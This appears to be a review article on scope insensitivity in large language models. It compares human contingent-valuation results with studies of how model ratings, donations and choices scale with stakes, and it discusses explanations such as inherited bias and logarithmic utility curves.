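# Scope insensitivity and numeracy limits in language model responses to escalating stakes

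## What a proportional response to larger stakes would look like

Scope insensitivity, also called scope neglect, is a pattern in which a response changes little or not at all when the quantity at stake changes greatly. Economists and psychologists first described it in people, who often offer about the same sum to save a few thousand animals as to save a hundred times as many. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to continue text from human writing and are then trained further to answer questions. They too rate outcomes, recommend budgets and pick between options. Researchers can therefore test whether a model's answers keep pace when the stakes, meaning the lives or money that could be gained or lost or the severity of harm, grow tenfold or a thousandfold. This has some practical importance because models have begun to act on people's behalf.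 Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, give the example of the trading platform Robinhood, which lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them.

### The bird survey

The best-known result in humans comes from a questionnaire about waterfowl, which adults filled in at two shopping malls in the US state of Georgia in May and June 1991. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues designed it after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 and described it in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992). Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks people to put a price on things no market sells, such as the survival of wild birds. Exxon expected government trustees to use the method to estimate the damage from the spill, and it hired the team to investigate whether such estimates are valid. A team member later wrote that Exxon didn't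 influence the choice of topics or how the work was done, though the company plainly had an interest in a result that discredited the method.

Survey respondents read that migratory birds die each year in ponds of waste oil, and that owners could cover the ponds with wire nets. They then stated the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, to prevent the deaths. One group read that the nets would save about 2,000 birds a year, a second group 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

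Statistical tests found no significant difference between any two of the groups. Offers varied widely, so the survey could have missed a small rise. A rough calculation from the reported standard deviations puts the largest plausible difference between the groups with the fewest and most birds at about $37, which is still very small for a hundredfold increase in birds. The team also discarded about 29 per cent of the questionnaires, mostly because the respondent gave no figure or wrote zero as a protest, but reports reaching the same conclusions with other ways of cleaning the data.

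The wording is a more serious complication. Respondents read both the number of birds killed and the share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route this represented, which was given as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent". Respondents who paid attention to the share and ignored the count could reasonably have offered similar sums in all three versions, because the shares hardly differed.

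Later surveys make it unlikely that the bird survey's result was a fluke. Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, reviewed 111 studies that, like the bird survey, compared separate groups of respondents. A study passes this kind of scope test if people offer more money for a larger amount of the good. By their weighted count, 46 per cent passed and 54 per cent failed, and the failure rate was higher in the later studies (59 per cent) than in the earlier ones (49 per cent). Human insensitivity to scope is therefore common but not universal, so any comparison of a model with "the human pattern" needs to specify which pattern is meant.

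Economists still argue over what the failures mean. The economist Jerry Hausman first criticised the method with Peter Diamond in 1994, largely over scope, and called it "hopeless" in 2012, according to an OECD overview that also points to detailed replies. Part of the dispute is about terminology. *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a review of the tests, prefers "scope" to the older term "embedding" because researchers had used the latter for several phenomena, some of which economic theory predicts. Another part is about how much offers should rise. In *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation*, Whitehead (2025) distinguishes the statistical question of whether offers rise from the economic question of whether they rise by a plausible amount.

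Passing a scope test requires much less than responding in proportion. If $80 is the right price for 2,000 birds, a household responding in proportion would offer $8,000 a year for 200,000. That is a quarter of the income of a household earning $32,000, and Desvousges and colleagues threw out offers above that share as unreasonable. Their hypothesis required only that offers increase with the number of birds. Proportionality is best treated as a fixed benchmark, and whether a good answer should reach it is a separate question.

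### Why people's answers stay flat

One explanation, associated with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, is that respondents react to a mental image. They imagine a single exhausted bird soaked in oil, and their feeling about that image determines how much they offer to pay. Two hundred thousand birds produce much the same image as two thousand, so the number of birds has almost no effect on the amount.

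In 1992, Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch proposed instead that people who agree to pay are buying moral satisfaction. The pleasure of supporting a good cause, which economists call warm glow, comes from the act of giving and depends little on how much the gift achieves. Burrows and colleagues take the weak responses in their review as a sign that warm glow is an important part of such offers. The inference is reasonable but inconclusive, because the image account predicts equally weak responses.

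The third account is about "psychic numbing," a term the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton introduced for the lack of emotional response to the mass deaths at Hiroshima. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a paper on the design of charts about suffering, describes both this and a related effect called compassion fade, which appears even with small numbers. For example, victims presented as one family attract more donations than the same victims presented as separate individuals.

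Unlike the other two accounts, numbing predicts a response that keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Dyer and Kolic (2020), in *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic*, looked for this pattern in about 19 million posts from 12 countries. As daily deaths rose, words about death took up a larger share of the posts, but the share grew far more slowly than the deaths did, and emotional language declined. The posts can't show whether numbing was the cause, because deaths rose over weeks in which the news also became familiar, and boredom would have changed the posts in similar ways.

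### Shapes of the response curve

A response curve shows how the response to a question, R, changes with the quantity stated in the question, N. The response may be a rating, a price or the probability of a choice. Most of the curves researchers report have one of six shapes. The table gives an invented example of each, scaled so that R = 1 when N = 1.

| Shape | Rule | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
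|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Response rises in proportion | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Power, exponent 0.37 | Each tenfold rise multiplies the response by 2.3 | 1 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 13 |
| Logarithmic | Each tenfold rise adds 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Saturating | Response approaches a limit of 11 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Step | Response jumps once, at a threshold | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Erratic | No stable order | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

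The power curve does most of the work in this field because a single number describes how steep it is:

R = k × N^ρ

In the power function R = kN^ρ, R is the response, N is the quantity, k sets the level of the response, and ρ is the magnitude exponent. When ρ = 1, the response is proportional to the quantity. When ρ is between 0 and 1, each additional unit raises the response by less than the one before, and when ρ is near 0, the response is almost flat. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log R = log k + ρ log N, so the curve becomes a straight line with slope ρ when both axes are logarithmic.

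That slope is also the elasticity, the percentage change in the response for a one per cent change in the quantity. Any two points yield an average elasticity, whatever the true shape of the curve between them:

elasticity = log(R₂ / R₁) / log(N₂ / N₁)

For the birds, the elasticity is log(88/80) divided by log(200,000/2,000), or about 0.02 over a hundredfold range. The medians give exactly zero. Desvousges and colleagues also fitted statistical models to the same offers, and some of the models allow for age, attitudes and hunting habits. The models give higher figures, but none much above 0.1. Of the 21 studies that Burrows and colleagues could analyse this way, nine had elasticities below 0.10 and only three exceeded 0.5.

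Small differences in the exponent turn into enormous differences once the stakes grow by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

| Exponent | Where a value of this size comes from | Tenfold stakes multiply the response by | Thousandfold stakes multiply it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strict proportion | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.88 | Classic estimate from human choices about money | 7.6 | 437 |
| 0.37 | Highest of nine models in Marks and Vollberg | 2.3 | 13 |
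| 0.32 | Human judgements of war deaths, cited by Dyer and Kolic | 2.1 | 9 |
| 0.1 | Illustration | 1.3 | 2 |
| 0.02 | The bird survey of Desvousges and colleagues | 1.05 | 1.15 |

The model figure comes from Marks and Vollberg, who asked nine chat models, including gpt-5.2, claude-sonnet-4.5 and gemini-3-flash, to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose a stated sum. When each sum came in its own prompt, the fitted exponents ran from 0.01 (gpt-4o-mini) to 0.37. They compare these with a human exponent of 0.88, but that comes from choices between gambles, so the comparison mixes ratings with choices. The sums also ran only from £0.20 to £12, a sixtyfold range, so the thousandfold column is calculated from the exponent and not from any model's rating of a sum such as £12,000.

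An exponent can also make responses look more orderly than they are, because the fitting procedure returns a value of ρ for a step or an erratic scatter as well as for a power curve. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports something like a step in models of the GPT-4 and Claude families, some of which reversed their answer about banning a social media user once the prompt mentioned sleepless nights and anxiety. The prompt added a harm rather than increasing a number, so the case only hints at how a threshold in quantity might behave. An average elasticity across such a jump would depend almost entirely on which two points the experimenter chose.

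Logarithmic and power curves are hard to tell apart even with plenty of data. The logarithmic form follows from Weber's law, the rule that people tell two amounts apart by their ratio, not their difference, if we assume that every just-noticeable step feels equally large. Dyer and Kolic fitted both forms, and a straight line, to the relationship between daily deaths and the share of words about death in twelve countries. The logarithmic curve fitted best in seven countries, the straight line in three and the power curve in two, but the average errors of the logarithmic and power curves were almost identical (0.149 and 0.151 of the range of the data, against 0.160 for the straight line). An experiment that tests a language model on only three or four quantities is very unlikely to do better. It can show that a response bends, but usually not which formula describes the bend.

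### What kind of answer the model gives

The curve also depends on what the question asks for. Most experiments ask for a rating, a sum of money or a choice, and each limits the curve's possible shapes differently.

Ratings are the easiest to collect and the easiest to misread, because the scale has a top. Suppose a model rates the seriousness of a disaster from 0 to 100 in whole numbers, and gives one death a 1. In strict proportion, 100 deaths would receive 100, and a thousand or a million deaths could receive nothing higher. If the smallest rating above zero is R_min and the largest is R_max, the steepest average exponent that the scale can register between the smallest and largest quantity is:

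ρ_max = log(R_max / R_min) / log(N_max / N_min)

If ratings rise as a power of the stakes and the smallest stake is rated 1, the largest possible exponent over a thousandfold range is about 0.67 for whole numbers from 0 to 100, 0.33 for 0 to 10, and 0.28 for a seven-point scale that starts at 1. Over a millionfold range, each figure halves. Decimals could in principle allow a proportional response over a thousandfold range on the 0 to 100 scale, but the model would have to rate the smallest stake 0.1 or less, and a respondent who sees one case at a time has no reason to leave so much room above it. A flat rating over a huge range is therefore partly due to the scale.

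A model's ratings can reach the top of a scale sooner than a proportional response would. Marks and Vollberg used a scale from −50 to +50, which has enough steps for a nearly proportional response to sums between £0.20 and £12. Yet gemini-3-flash, rating one sum at a time, gave gains of £2 or less an average of about 38 and gains of £6 to £12 an average of about 50, the highest rating available. It could not have rated a gain of £6,000 any higher. This method is called single evaluation because each amount comes in its own prompt, just as each mall visitor saw only one number of birds. In joint evaluation, the model rates several amounts together and can see their range. When two of the models also rated the sums jointly, their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so the scale itself had not prevented a proportional answer.

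The meaning of the points on a scale is also ambiguous. An instruction to rate harm from 0 to 100 doesn't specify that 80 means twice as much harm as 40. A respondent might treat the points as steps of severity, as on the Richter scale for earthquakes, where each whole number marks a tenfold increase in measured shaking. Ratings that rise by equal amounts with every tenfold increase in the stakes would then be accurate, even though their elasticity is low.

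The design of the rating scale also affects the answers. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five recent models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, score the same texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. Changing one feature of the scale, such as the number of points or the use of negative values, shifted the scores by about a tenth of the scale on average. The study did not vary the stakes, but a tenfold rise in stakes could produce a shift of the same size. At an exponent of 0.1, it would lift a rating of 40 out of 100 to about 50. An experimenter who changes the scale along with the stakes could easily mistake one effect for the other.

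Some rating experiments can't produce a curve of response against stakes. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) had 20 models rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to order a war, and the prompts described civilian victims only as "low" or "high". The ratings can show whether more victims make a model less willing, but not whether the change is proportional, because the prompts don't give the number of victims.

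A sum of money has no fixed maximum, so a recommended budget can in principle grow with the stakes over any range, but the payer's resources limit it. A household runs out of income, as the $8,000 for birds illustrates, while a government or a large company can spend far more. If the prompt doesn't specify whose money is involved, the budget rests on a guess about that limit. Averages can also mislead, because a few large offers can pull the mean far above the typical offer. In the bird survey, the mean was more than three times the median.

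A forced choice, in which the model must pick one of two outcomes, reveals the exponent only if it involves a trade-off. A model that always prefers saving 1,000 people to saving 10 might value lives in strict proportion, or it might have an exponent of 0.1, because any rising curve gives the larger number a higher value. Suppose instead that the model must choose between saving 400 people for certain and an even chance of saving either 1,000 people or no one. If it weighs each outcome's value by its probability, the gamble is better when 0.5 × 1,000^ρ is greater than 400^ρ, which happens when the exponent ρ is above about 0.76. A model with an exponent of 0.88 would gamble, and one with an exponent of 0.37 would take the sure 400.

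Experimenters can also use trades between different goods to estimate an exchange rate, the number of units of one good that a model chooses as often as one unit of another. They raise the amount on one side until the model picks each side equally often. This balancing amount has no upper limit, whereas the probability of a choice cannot exceed 1. Experimenters can therefore use choices to measure a model's response to stakes over a far wider range than they can with ratings, but this takes many more questions.

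### Four explanations

Researchers who find a flat or bending curve in a language model have four broad explanations to choose from.

- Models have absorbed human scope neglect from the text and human feedback on which developers train them, and they reproduce it.
- Models hold a value curve that flattens with quantity, so that each further life or pound adds less than the one before, as it would if value rose with the logarithm of the amount.
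- Models handle large numbers badly, and quantities that differ a thousandfold have too little effect on the answer because the model reads, compares or uses them inaccurately.
- Some stakes ought not to move the answer, because the right response depends on a duty, a rule or a threshold that a larger number leaves unchanged.

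## The view that models have absorbed human scope neglect

The simplest explanation for a flat response curve is that models learned it from people. Their training text includes charity appeals, news reports and arguments about budgets. If people use much the same words and ask for much the same sums whether a flood has ten victims or ten thousand, a model that predicts their writing well will give similar answers about both floods. Later training could strengthen this pattern, because developers adjust models using human ratings of their answers. A rater who sees one recommended budget at a time, like a mall visitor who saw one number of birds, can't easily tell that the sum is too small for the problem.

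If models learned scope neglect this way, they should resemble people in other respects too. People usually respond more to quantity when they can compare several amounts, so models should as well. Scope neglect should already appear in base models, which have only been trained to predict text. Models should also share other peculiarities of human judgement, such as giving extra weight to losses when choosing between gambles.

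### A test of company spending

An early test was an informal 2023 experiment on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. The prompt described a company with a problem that made some percentage of its workforce lose the equivalent of one working day a week. The model had to name a reasonable percentage of revenue to spend on solving the problem, as a quick "gut" reaction with no explanation. Each workforce percentage went into a separate chat.

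Once the problem affected more than 25 per cent of the staff, the model gave exactly the same answer however many more it affected. This is easier to call a mistake than offering the same amount of money however many birds it would save. A company loses twice as many working days when a problem affects twice as many employees, so it has an ordinary business reason to spend about twice as much on fixing it. The answers also barely changed when the affected employees couldn't work at all, although that meant about five times as much lost work.

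When the prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning first, the answers became more erratic but still didn't scale with the percentages, and the explanation often had no clear link to the final figure. Putting all the questions in one chat did help. The experimenter suggested that the model was keeping its answers consistent with earlier ones. But the questions ran from the smallest percentage to the largest, so the model may just have continued a rising series.

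The experimenter suggested that the model had either inherited scope insensitivity from its training data or independently learned a useful shortcut that ignores scale, such as judging a problem by a typical example. A third possibility was that the model had good reasons to hold spending steady, but the experimenter thought this unlikely because its stated reasons were so poor. The test was quick and covered only one model, which is now long out of date. It is mainly of interest because a much more careful study later found the same difference between separate and shared prompts.

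### Ratings of money won and lost

Marks and Vollberg ran that study, collecting their main data in June 2026. They told each model that it was about to pick one of two shapes at random and would win (or lose) a stated sum if it picked the correct one. The model then rated how it would feel on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They tested 20 sums, each as a gain and as a loss.

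Marks and Vollberg tested nine chat models and one base model. For each chat model and condition, they simulated 30 participants, each a separate run of the same model with its own set or order of questions. These runs show how repeatable one model's answers are, but they are not like 30 different people, so agreement between different models is better evidence of a general pattern.

All nine chat models did single evaluation, rating one sum per prompt. Two of them, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, also rated the sums in two other ways. In the memory condition, they still rated one sum at a time, but the previous questions and their answers stayed in the prompt. In joint evaluation, they received all 40 outcomes as a numbered list and rated them in one reply.

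A second study replaced the shapes with a stock-trading app. The model read that a stock had moved by some percentage and rated how it would feel to discover that it owned the stock. The table gives the magnitude exponents of the two models in both studies. Its last column shows how a rating changes when the sum rises sixtyfold, from £0.20 to £12.

| How the model rated the outcomes | Exponents, money | Exponents, stocks | Sixtyfold money multiplies the rating by |
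|---|---|---|---|
| One per prompt | 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.26 to 0.43 | 1.9 to 2.3 |
| One at a time, earlier ratings in view | 0.34 to 0.56 | 0.52 to 0.68 | 4 to 10 |
| All in one list | 0.87 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 | 35 to 55 |

The top and bottom rows differ greatly. When a sum grows 60-fold, an exponent of 0.2 multiplies the rating by about 2.3, while an exponent of 0.9 multiplies it by about 40. On the fitted curve for kimi-k2.5, a £0.20 win is rated about 13 and a £12 win about 30 when each has its own prompt. When the sums share a list, the same wins are rated about 1 and 50.

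These results fit the inheritance view in two ways. First, people also judge differently when they can compare options. Research by the psychologist Christopher Hsee, which Marks and Vollberg cite, found that people can use features that are hard to judge alone when they see the options side by side. Second, the base model, Meta's llama-3.1-405b, also had a very flat curve, with an exponent of about 0.07, so later training can't be the only cause.

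The base-model result is tentative, though. The data came from an earlier round with slightly different prompts, and the provider withdrew the model before Marks and Vollberg could repeat the test. A base model also has to answer by completing a sentence, so an exponent near zero could mean that it had absorbed a human curve, or just that it produced a plausible rating for a win without using the amount much.

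### What a list of amounts reveals

The joint ratings may partly reflect the list format rather than real values that single prompts had hidden. A list shows the model the largest and smallest amounts, and so how widely to spread its ratings. The individual ratings suggest that this effect was important. In 25 of the 30 joint runs with money, gpt-5-nano used the amount as the rating, so a £12 win got 12 and a £12 loss got −12. Kimi-k2.5 instead used almost the whole scale, and its fitted curve for gains reached 50 at the largest sum.

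The models used the amounts, not only their order. Half the sums on the list were £2 or less. If kimi-k2.5 had spaced its ratings evenly from the smallest sum to the largest, it would have rated a £2 win near 25. The curve fitted to its ratings gives about 9, close to the proportional figure. The model can therefore apply a proportional rule to a list of numbers, but this doesn't show that it values £12 sixty times as much as £0.20, because it can turn the amounts in the prompt directly into ratings.

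The change of format could also have contributed, since in joint evaluation the model gives only a list of ratings. But format is probably not the whole explanation, because the exponents also rose, though not as far, in the memory condition, where the model still gave one rating at a time. Individual runs differed a great deal. Some produced nearly straight lines and others nearly flat steps, perhaps because the first few ratings left more or less room for the rest.

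Marks and Vollberg didn't repeat the test on a wider or unlimited scale, which they list as a natural next step. They argue that the limits of the scale can't explain everything, because a symmetrical scale wouldn't cause gains and losses to differ. That is a fair point about gains and losses, but it doesn't establish how much of the flattening comes from the scale.

A much wider range of money would make a better test. Between £10 and £10 million, a realistic forecast of someone's happiness should rise less than proportionally, because few people would expect the larger prize to feel a million times as good. If a model still gave ratings in strict proportion, it would probably be copying the numbers rather than forecasting a feeling. The actual range was less than two orders of magnitude. It also covered small sums of money, so we can't infer from the exponents how the same models would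 rate ten deaths against ten thousand.

### Choices over the same sums

The models also chose between a gamble and a sure amount, and their choices were quite different from their single ratings. Five of the nine chat models (gemini-3-flash, grok-4.3, kimi-k2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-5.2 and gpt-5-nano) mostly followed expected value, which is the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. With one choice per prompt, they took the gamble 94.3 to 99.9 per cent of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10 per cent of the time when it was lower.

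A model that chose according to its single ratings could not have done this. Suppose it has an even chance of winning £12 or nothing, and the alternative is a sure amount S. With an exponent ρ, the two options are equally good when:

0.5 × 12^ρ = S^ρ, so S = 12 × 0.5^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 1, S is £6, the expected value. At ρ = 0.2, S falls to about 38p, so the model would take a sure 50p over the gamble. Choices that follow expected value in such gambles therefore imply an exponent much closer to 1 than to 0.2.

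The other four models followed expected value less closely. Claude-sonnet-4.5 took the better gamble 83.5 per cent of the time and llama-3.1-70b 73 per cent. Gpt-4o-mini gambled on more than half the trials even when the gamble was worse, and llama-4-maverick rarely gambled. Most models also preferred the sure option when the expected values were equal. In the stock task, which included only gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, choices followed expected value almost perfectly in most conditions.

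Every choice puts at least two amounts in the same prompt, so the contrast with single ratings may be another effect of comparison. Marks and Vollberg make this point and don't claim that the models keep separate values for feelings and decisions. They also found no robust evidence that a model's own ratings predicted its choices better than the amounts of money did. For the inheritance view, this means that what a model absorbed about the feeling of winning money doesn't necessarily determine its choices.

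### Giving to one victim or to millions

Money is a poor substitute for lives in tests of scope neglect. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) is the largest recent test with victims, and covered 16 models in March and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4. It mainly examined the identifiable victim effect, people's tendency to give more to one person with a name and a story than to a large group described by statistics. In most of the experiments, the model read about a humanitarian crisis and chose how much of $5 to donate, in whole dollars.

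In one experiment, the models' average donation fell from $3.29 for a single victim to $2.38 for 3 million, an elasticity of about −0.02. Raiyan presents this as a copy of the human numbing curve, but numbing predicts that donations will rise more slowly as the number of victims grows, not that they will fall, so the result is closer to compassion fade. The number of victims explained only 6 per cent of the variation in donations. Llama 3 70B responded strongly to the number of victims, while Qwen3-235B and IBM's Granite 3.3 didn't respond at all.

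Another experiment compared one victim with a group of eight. When the prompt gave a full story with names and ages, both received an average of $3.59 or $3.60, which Raiyan calls "perfect quantity neglect". When the prompt gave no identifying details, the single victim received slightly more on average, $3.33 compared with $3.13 for the group.

The $5 limit makes these results hard to interpret as scope neglect. A few dollars buy about the same amount of food whether one child is hungry or 3 million are, so a donor has no obvious reason to give more in the larger famine. A government's relief budget, by contrast, does need to grow with the number of victims. The limit also hides differences among generous models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and the chat version of Llama 3 8B, which both gave the full $5 every time in the main experiment. The donations can show whether models prefer a story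 to a number, and whether this preference follows the same pattern as in people.

Comparison had a much weaker effect than it did in the money ratings. When the models had to divide $5 between a named girl, Rokia, and a fund for the more numerous statistical victims, they gave Rokia an average of $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept the rest.

Models do respond to the number of lives at stake when no story competes with it. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on dilemmas in which they could act to save some people at the cost of others, with everyone's personal characteristics kept neutral. Most models became more willing to act as the ratio of lives saved to lives lost rose from 1:10 to 10:1. For one Llama model, the probability of acting rose from 0.1 to 0.6. The ratio often had less effect when the same dilemmas were presented as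 images. Comparison therefore seems to help most when only the quantity differs and the model reads it as text.

### Resemblance to people

Some details of Raiyan's results look distinctly human. In work by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, people who did arithmetic before deciding how much to donate gave less to an identified child but no more to statistical victims. Similarly, the models gave an identified victim $2.84 after five arithmetic problems and $3.35 after five questions about feelings, while their gifts to statistical victims barely changed. Models that reported more distress also tended to give more, as people do. But the models filled in the questionnaire after choosing the donation, so the reported distress may be a justification for the gift rather than its cause.

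Other results don't fit the view that models copied the human bias. Telling people about the identifiable victim effect makes them give less to the identified victim. When Raiyan told the models about it, they gave the identified victim the same amount as before and cut the gift to the statistical victims by about 18 cents. In experiments by Kogut and Ritov, identifying details raised people's gifts for a single victim but not for a group of eight. In the models, these details raised gifts for both, slightly more for the group.

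Raiyan also told some models to think step by step before choosing, a method known as chain-of-thought prompting. This nearly tripled their preference for an identified victim, from 0.15 to 0.41 standard deviations, whereas careful deliberation usually weakens that preference in people. The preference disappeared only when the models were told to think about lives saved per dollar. Raiyan suggests that each sympathetic sentence in the reasoning leads to another, but didn't examine the reasoning to check. As with gpt-3.5-turbo, asking for reasons was not enough to make the answers depend on the numbers.

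The models also differed from each other more than a bias absorbed from human writing would suggest. Across all 16, the preference for an identified victim averaged 0.22 standard deviations, about twice the average from a review of human studies. For Kimi K2.5 it was 1.56, while GPT-5.2 had the opposite preference and gave $3.95 to statistical victims and $3.27 to an identified one. All these models learned from large amounts of human writing, so their later training must account for much of the difference. The two 70B versions of Llama 3 fit this explanation, with an effect of 0.47 in the base model and 1.38 in the chat model. Raiyan treats this comparison as suggestive, because the two versions may differ in other ways.

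This kind of variation also appears outside charity. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models divide sums of different sizes with another player. In the ultimatum game, the other player could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. The models' responses to larger stakes varied substantially, and only five of the ten behaved strategically.

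The money ratings differ from human judgement in another direction. Eight of the nine chat models rated gains more strongly than losses of the same size. Gemini-3-flash gave wins of £6 to £12 an average rating of about 50, but losses of that size only about −26. People in a similar task rated gains and losses about equally strongly. In choices, people usually give losses about twice the weight of gains, whereas the models gave both about the same weight. Simply copying human feelings or choices would not produce either result.

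It is less clear that the models' curves are flatter than people's. The human exponent of 0.88 comes from choices between gambles, and the models' exponents of 0.01 to 0.37 look typical of results from the environmental surveys that Burrows and colleagues reviewed. But those surveys involved different goods and different kinds of answers, and we can't tell from either comparison how people would rate the same sums one at a time.

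The ratings are harder to defend in extreme cases. On the fitted curve for gpt-4o-mini, a £0.20 win has a happiness rating of about 46 out of 50. A person who won 20p would be unlikely to report near-perfect happiness. The model seems to have responded to the win itself, which the prompt put in capital letters, and barely adjusted for the amount.

### Copying people or copying their writing

A defender of the inheritance view can answer much of this by arguing that what people write reflects their behaviour selectively. Marks and Vollberg note that positive emotion words are more frequent than negative ones across languages, even though bad events tend to affect people more strongly than good ones. A model that learned about feelings from this text could rate gains too highly even if no human had done so in an experiment. The base model's ratings also favoured gains, which supports this explanation,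 though this evidence has the weaknesses already described.

The same argument applies to the identifiable victim effect, for which the human evidence is itself disputed. Raiyan cites a large replication by Maier and colleagues that found no effect in hypothetical donations. Yet charities have long built their appeals around a single named child, and models are trained on those appeals. Models could easily have learned the style of fundraising letters better than the behaviour of the people who receive them.

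Models can also exaggerate human tendencies in other moral judgements. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested whether models rate someone's moral character more highly after learning that the person is a victim, as people tend to do. The models generally showed this bias as strongly as people or more strongly. On a nine-point scale, being a victim raised the rating by 0.5 in DeepSeek V3.1, which was close to the human result, and by 1.9 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. But none of the models penalised victims for having given prior consent, which is another human bias.

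Models can also react to stakes more strongly than people do. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* compared models with people on the social media ban described earlier. The prospect of preventing harm shifted people's answers only moderately, while some of the larger commercial models reversed theirs. A model that had simply absorbed human neglect of consequences should not overreact to them. However, the scenario didn't test increasing quantities, so the result doesn't rule out scope neglect in the narrower sense of insensitivity to numbers.

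This more flexible version of the inheritance view fits the evidence better, but it is harder to refute. If models may exaggerate some human tendencies, omit others and pick up still others from writers' habits, almost any result can count as inherited. To test the view, researchers need to make a prediction from the text in advance. They could measure how steeply the sums in charity appeals or news reports rise with the number of victims, and check whether a base model's curve has about the same exponent.

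### Inherited habit or independent shortcut

The other explanation proposed in the gpt-3.5-turbo experiment was that models develop scope insensitivity on their own. This is plausible because the type of problem, such as a flood or a software fault, is often a better guide to a sensible response than the exact number of people affected. A model that relies mainly on the type will usually be about right, but it will go wrong when an experimenter multiplies the number by a thousand and keeps everything else fixed.

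Researchers have asked a similar question about simpler number tasks. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) tested GPT-3 for several effects known from human experiments and discussed whether it had "imitated or reinvented" them. One was the distance effect, in which people find two numbers harder to compare when they are close together. GPT-3 showed this effect too, but almost any system that stores quantities imprecisely would, so GPT-3 needn't have learned it from human text.

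GPT-3 also showed the SNARC effect, people's tendency to associate small numbers with the left and large ones with the right. Imitation is a more natural explanation for this effect, since a text model has no left hand or field of vision. But GPT-3 did not show anchoring, one of the best-known human biases, in which an irrelevant number influences a later estimate. Each of the two explanations may therefore be right about different effects, and resemblance to people isn't enough to decide between them.

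Some theories of human choice hold that people take shortcuts, and so are swayed by context, because they can't attend to everything at once. If a similar limit affected models, more capable ones should be swayed less. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested this with choices between ordinary and premium products, using cues that emphasised either pleasure or practical use. The two largest of four Qwen 3 models were less sensitive to the cues than the two smallest, but the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the 4-billion one. Extra reasoning didn't consistently reduce sensitivity. These results count against a simple capacity limit, though the experiment tested the effects of context and did not vary the size of the stakes.

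The two explanations also overlap. If people writing the training text rarely adjust their words or sums to the number of victims, a model can predict that text well while ignoring the number. The model would have developed this shortcut itself, but only because people neglect scope. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by training small models on text in which sums rise in proportion to the number of victims. If the models' answers to separate prompts still didn't vary with that number, the cause would have to be how they learn or handle quantities. If their answers became proportional, that would be much stronger evidence for inheritance than any resemblance between a finished model's answers and human survey results.

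## The view that models hold a value curve that flattens with quantity

Models' choices could add up to a consistent set of values, wherever their answers come from. On this view, a response levels off because of what the model values, not because it failed to notice the number. The main evidence comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), in which 23 language models chose between pairs of outcomes. A utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how strongly the chooser favours it, could predict most of the choices of the more capable models. For goods that come in amounts, such as lives saved, utility often rose with the logarithm of the amount. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2.

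### From forced choices to utilities

Each prompt in the study describes two outcomes, A and B, and asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. The model must answer with a single letter. The 500 outcomes in the main set range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. To study quantity, Mazeika and colleagues wrote outcomes of the form "N units of X", such as N people from a named country being saved from terminal illness.

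They usually ran each prompt ten times, at a setting that lets the answer vary, and presented every pair in both orders because models often favour one letter when neither outcome clearly wins. For example, GPT-4o always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever came first. In both orders, it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns the constant "A" into a 50–50 split, which implies that the model values a car at near $3,000.

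Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant answer "A" as an expression of indifference. As evidence, they show that the fitted utilities predict other choices much better after this averaging. The improvement justifies the averaging, but it would also appear if the model defaulted to one letter whenever it couldn't distinguish two outcomes.

The next step turns the choice frequencies into utilities. The Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, treats an outcome's utility as varying from moment to moment along a bell curve. Outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the chooser picks whichever outcome happens to have the higher utility at the time. If the two vary independently, the probability of choosing x over y is:

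P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If both spreads are 1, a gap of 1 between the means gives a 76 per cent chance of choosing the better outcome, and a gap of 2 gives 92 per cent. Keeping the gap at 1 and halving both spreads also gives 92 per cent. A fitting program searches for the means and spreads that best reproduce the observed frequencies. Some later work simplifies this step. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for example, gives every outcome a spread of 1 and estimates only the means.

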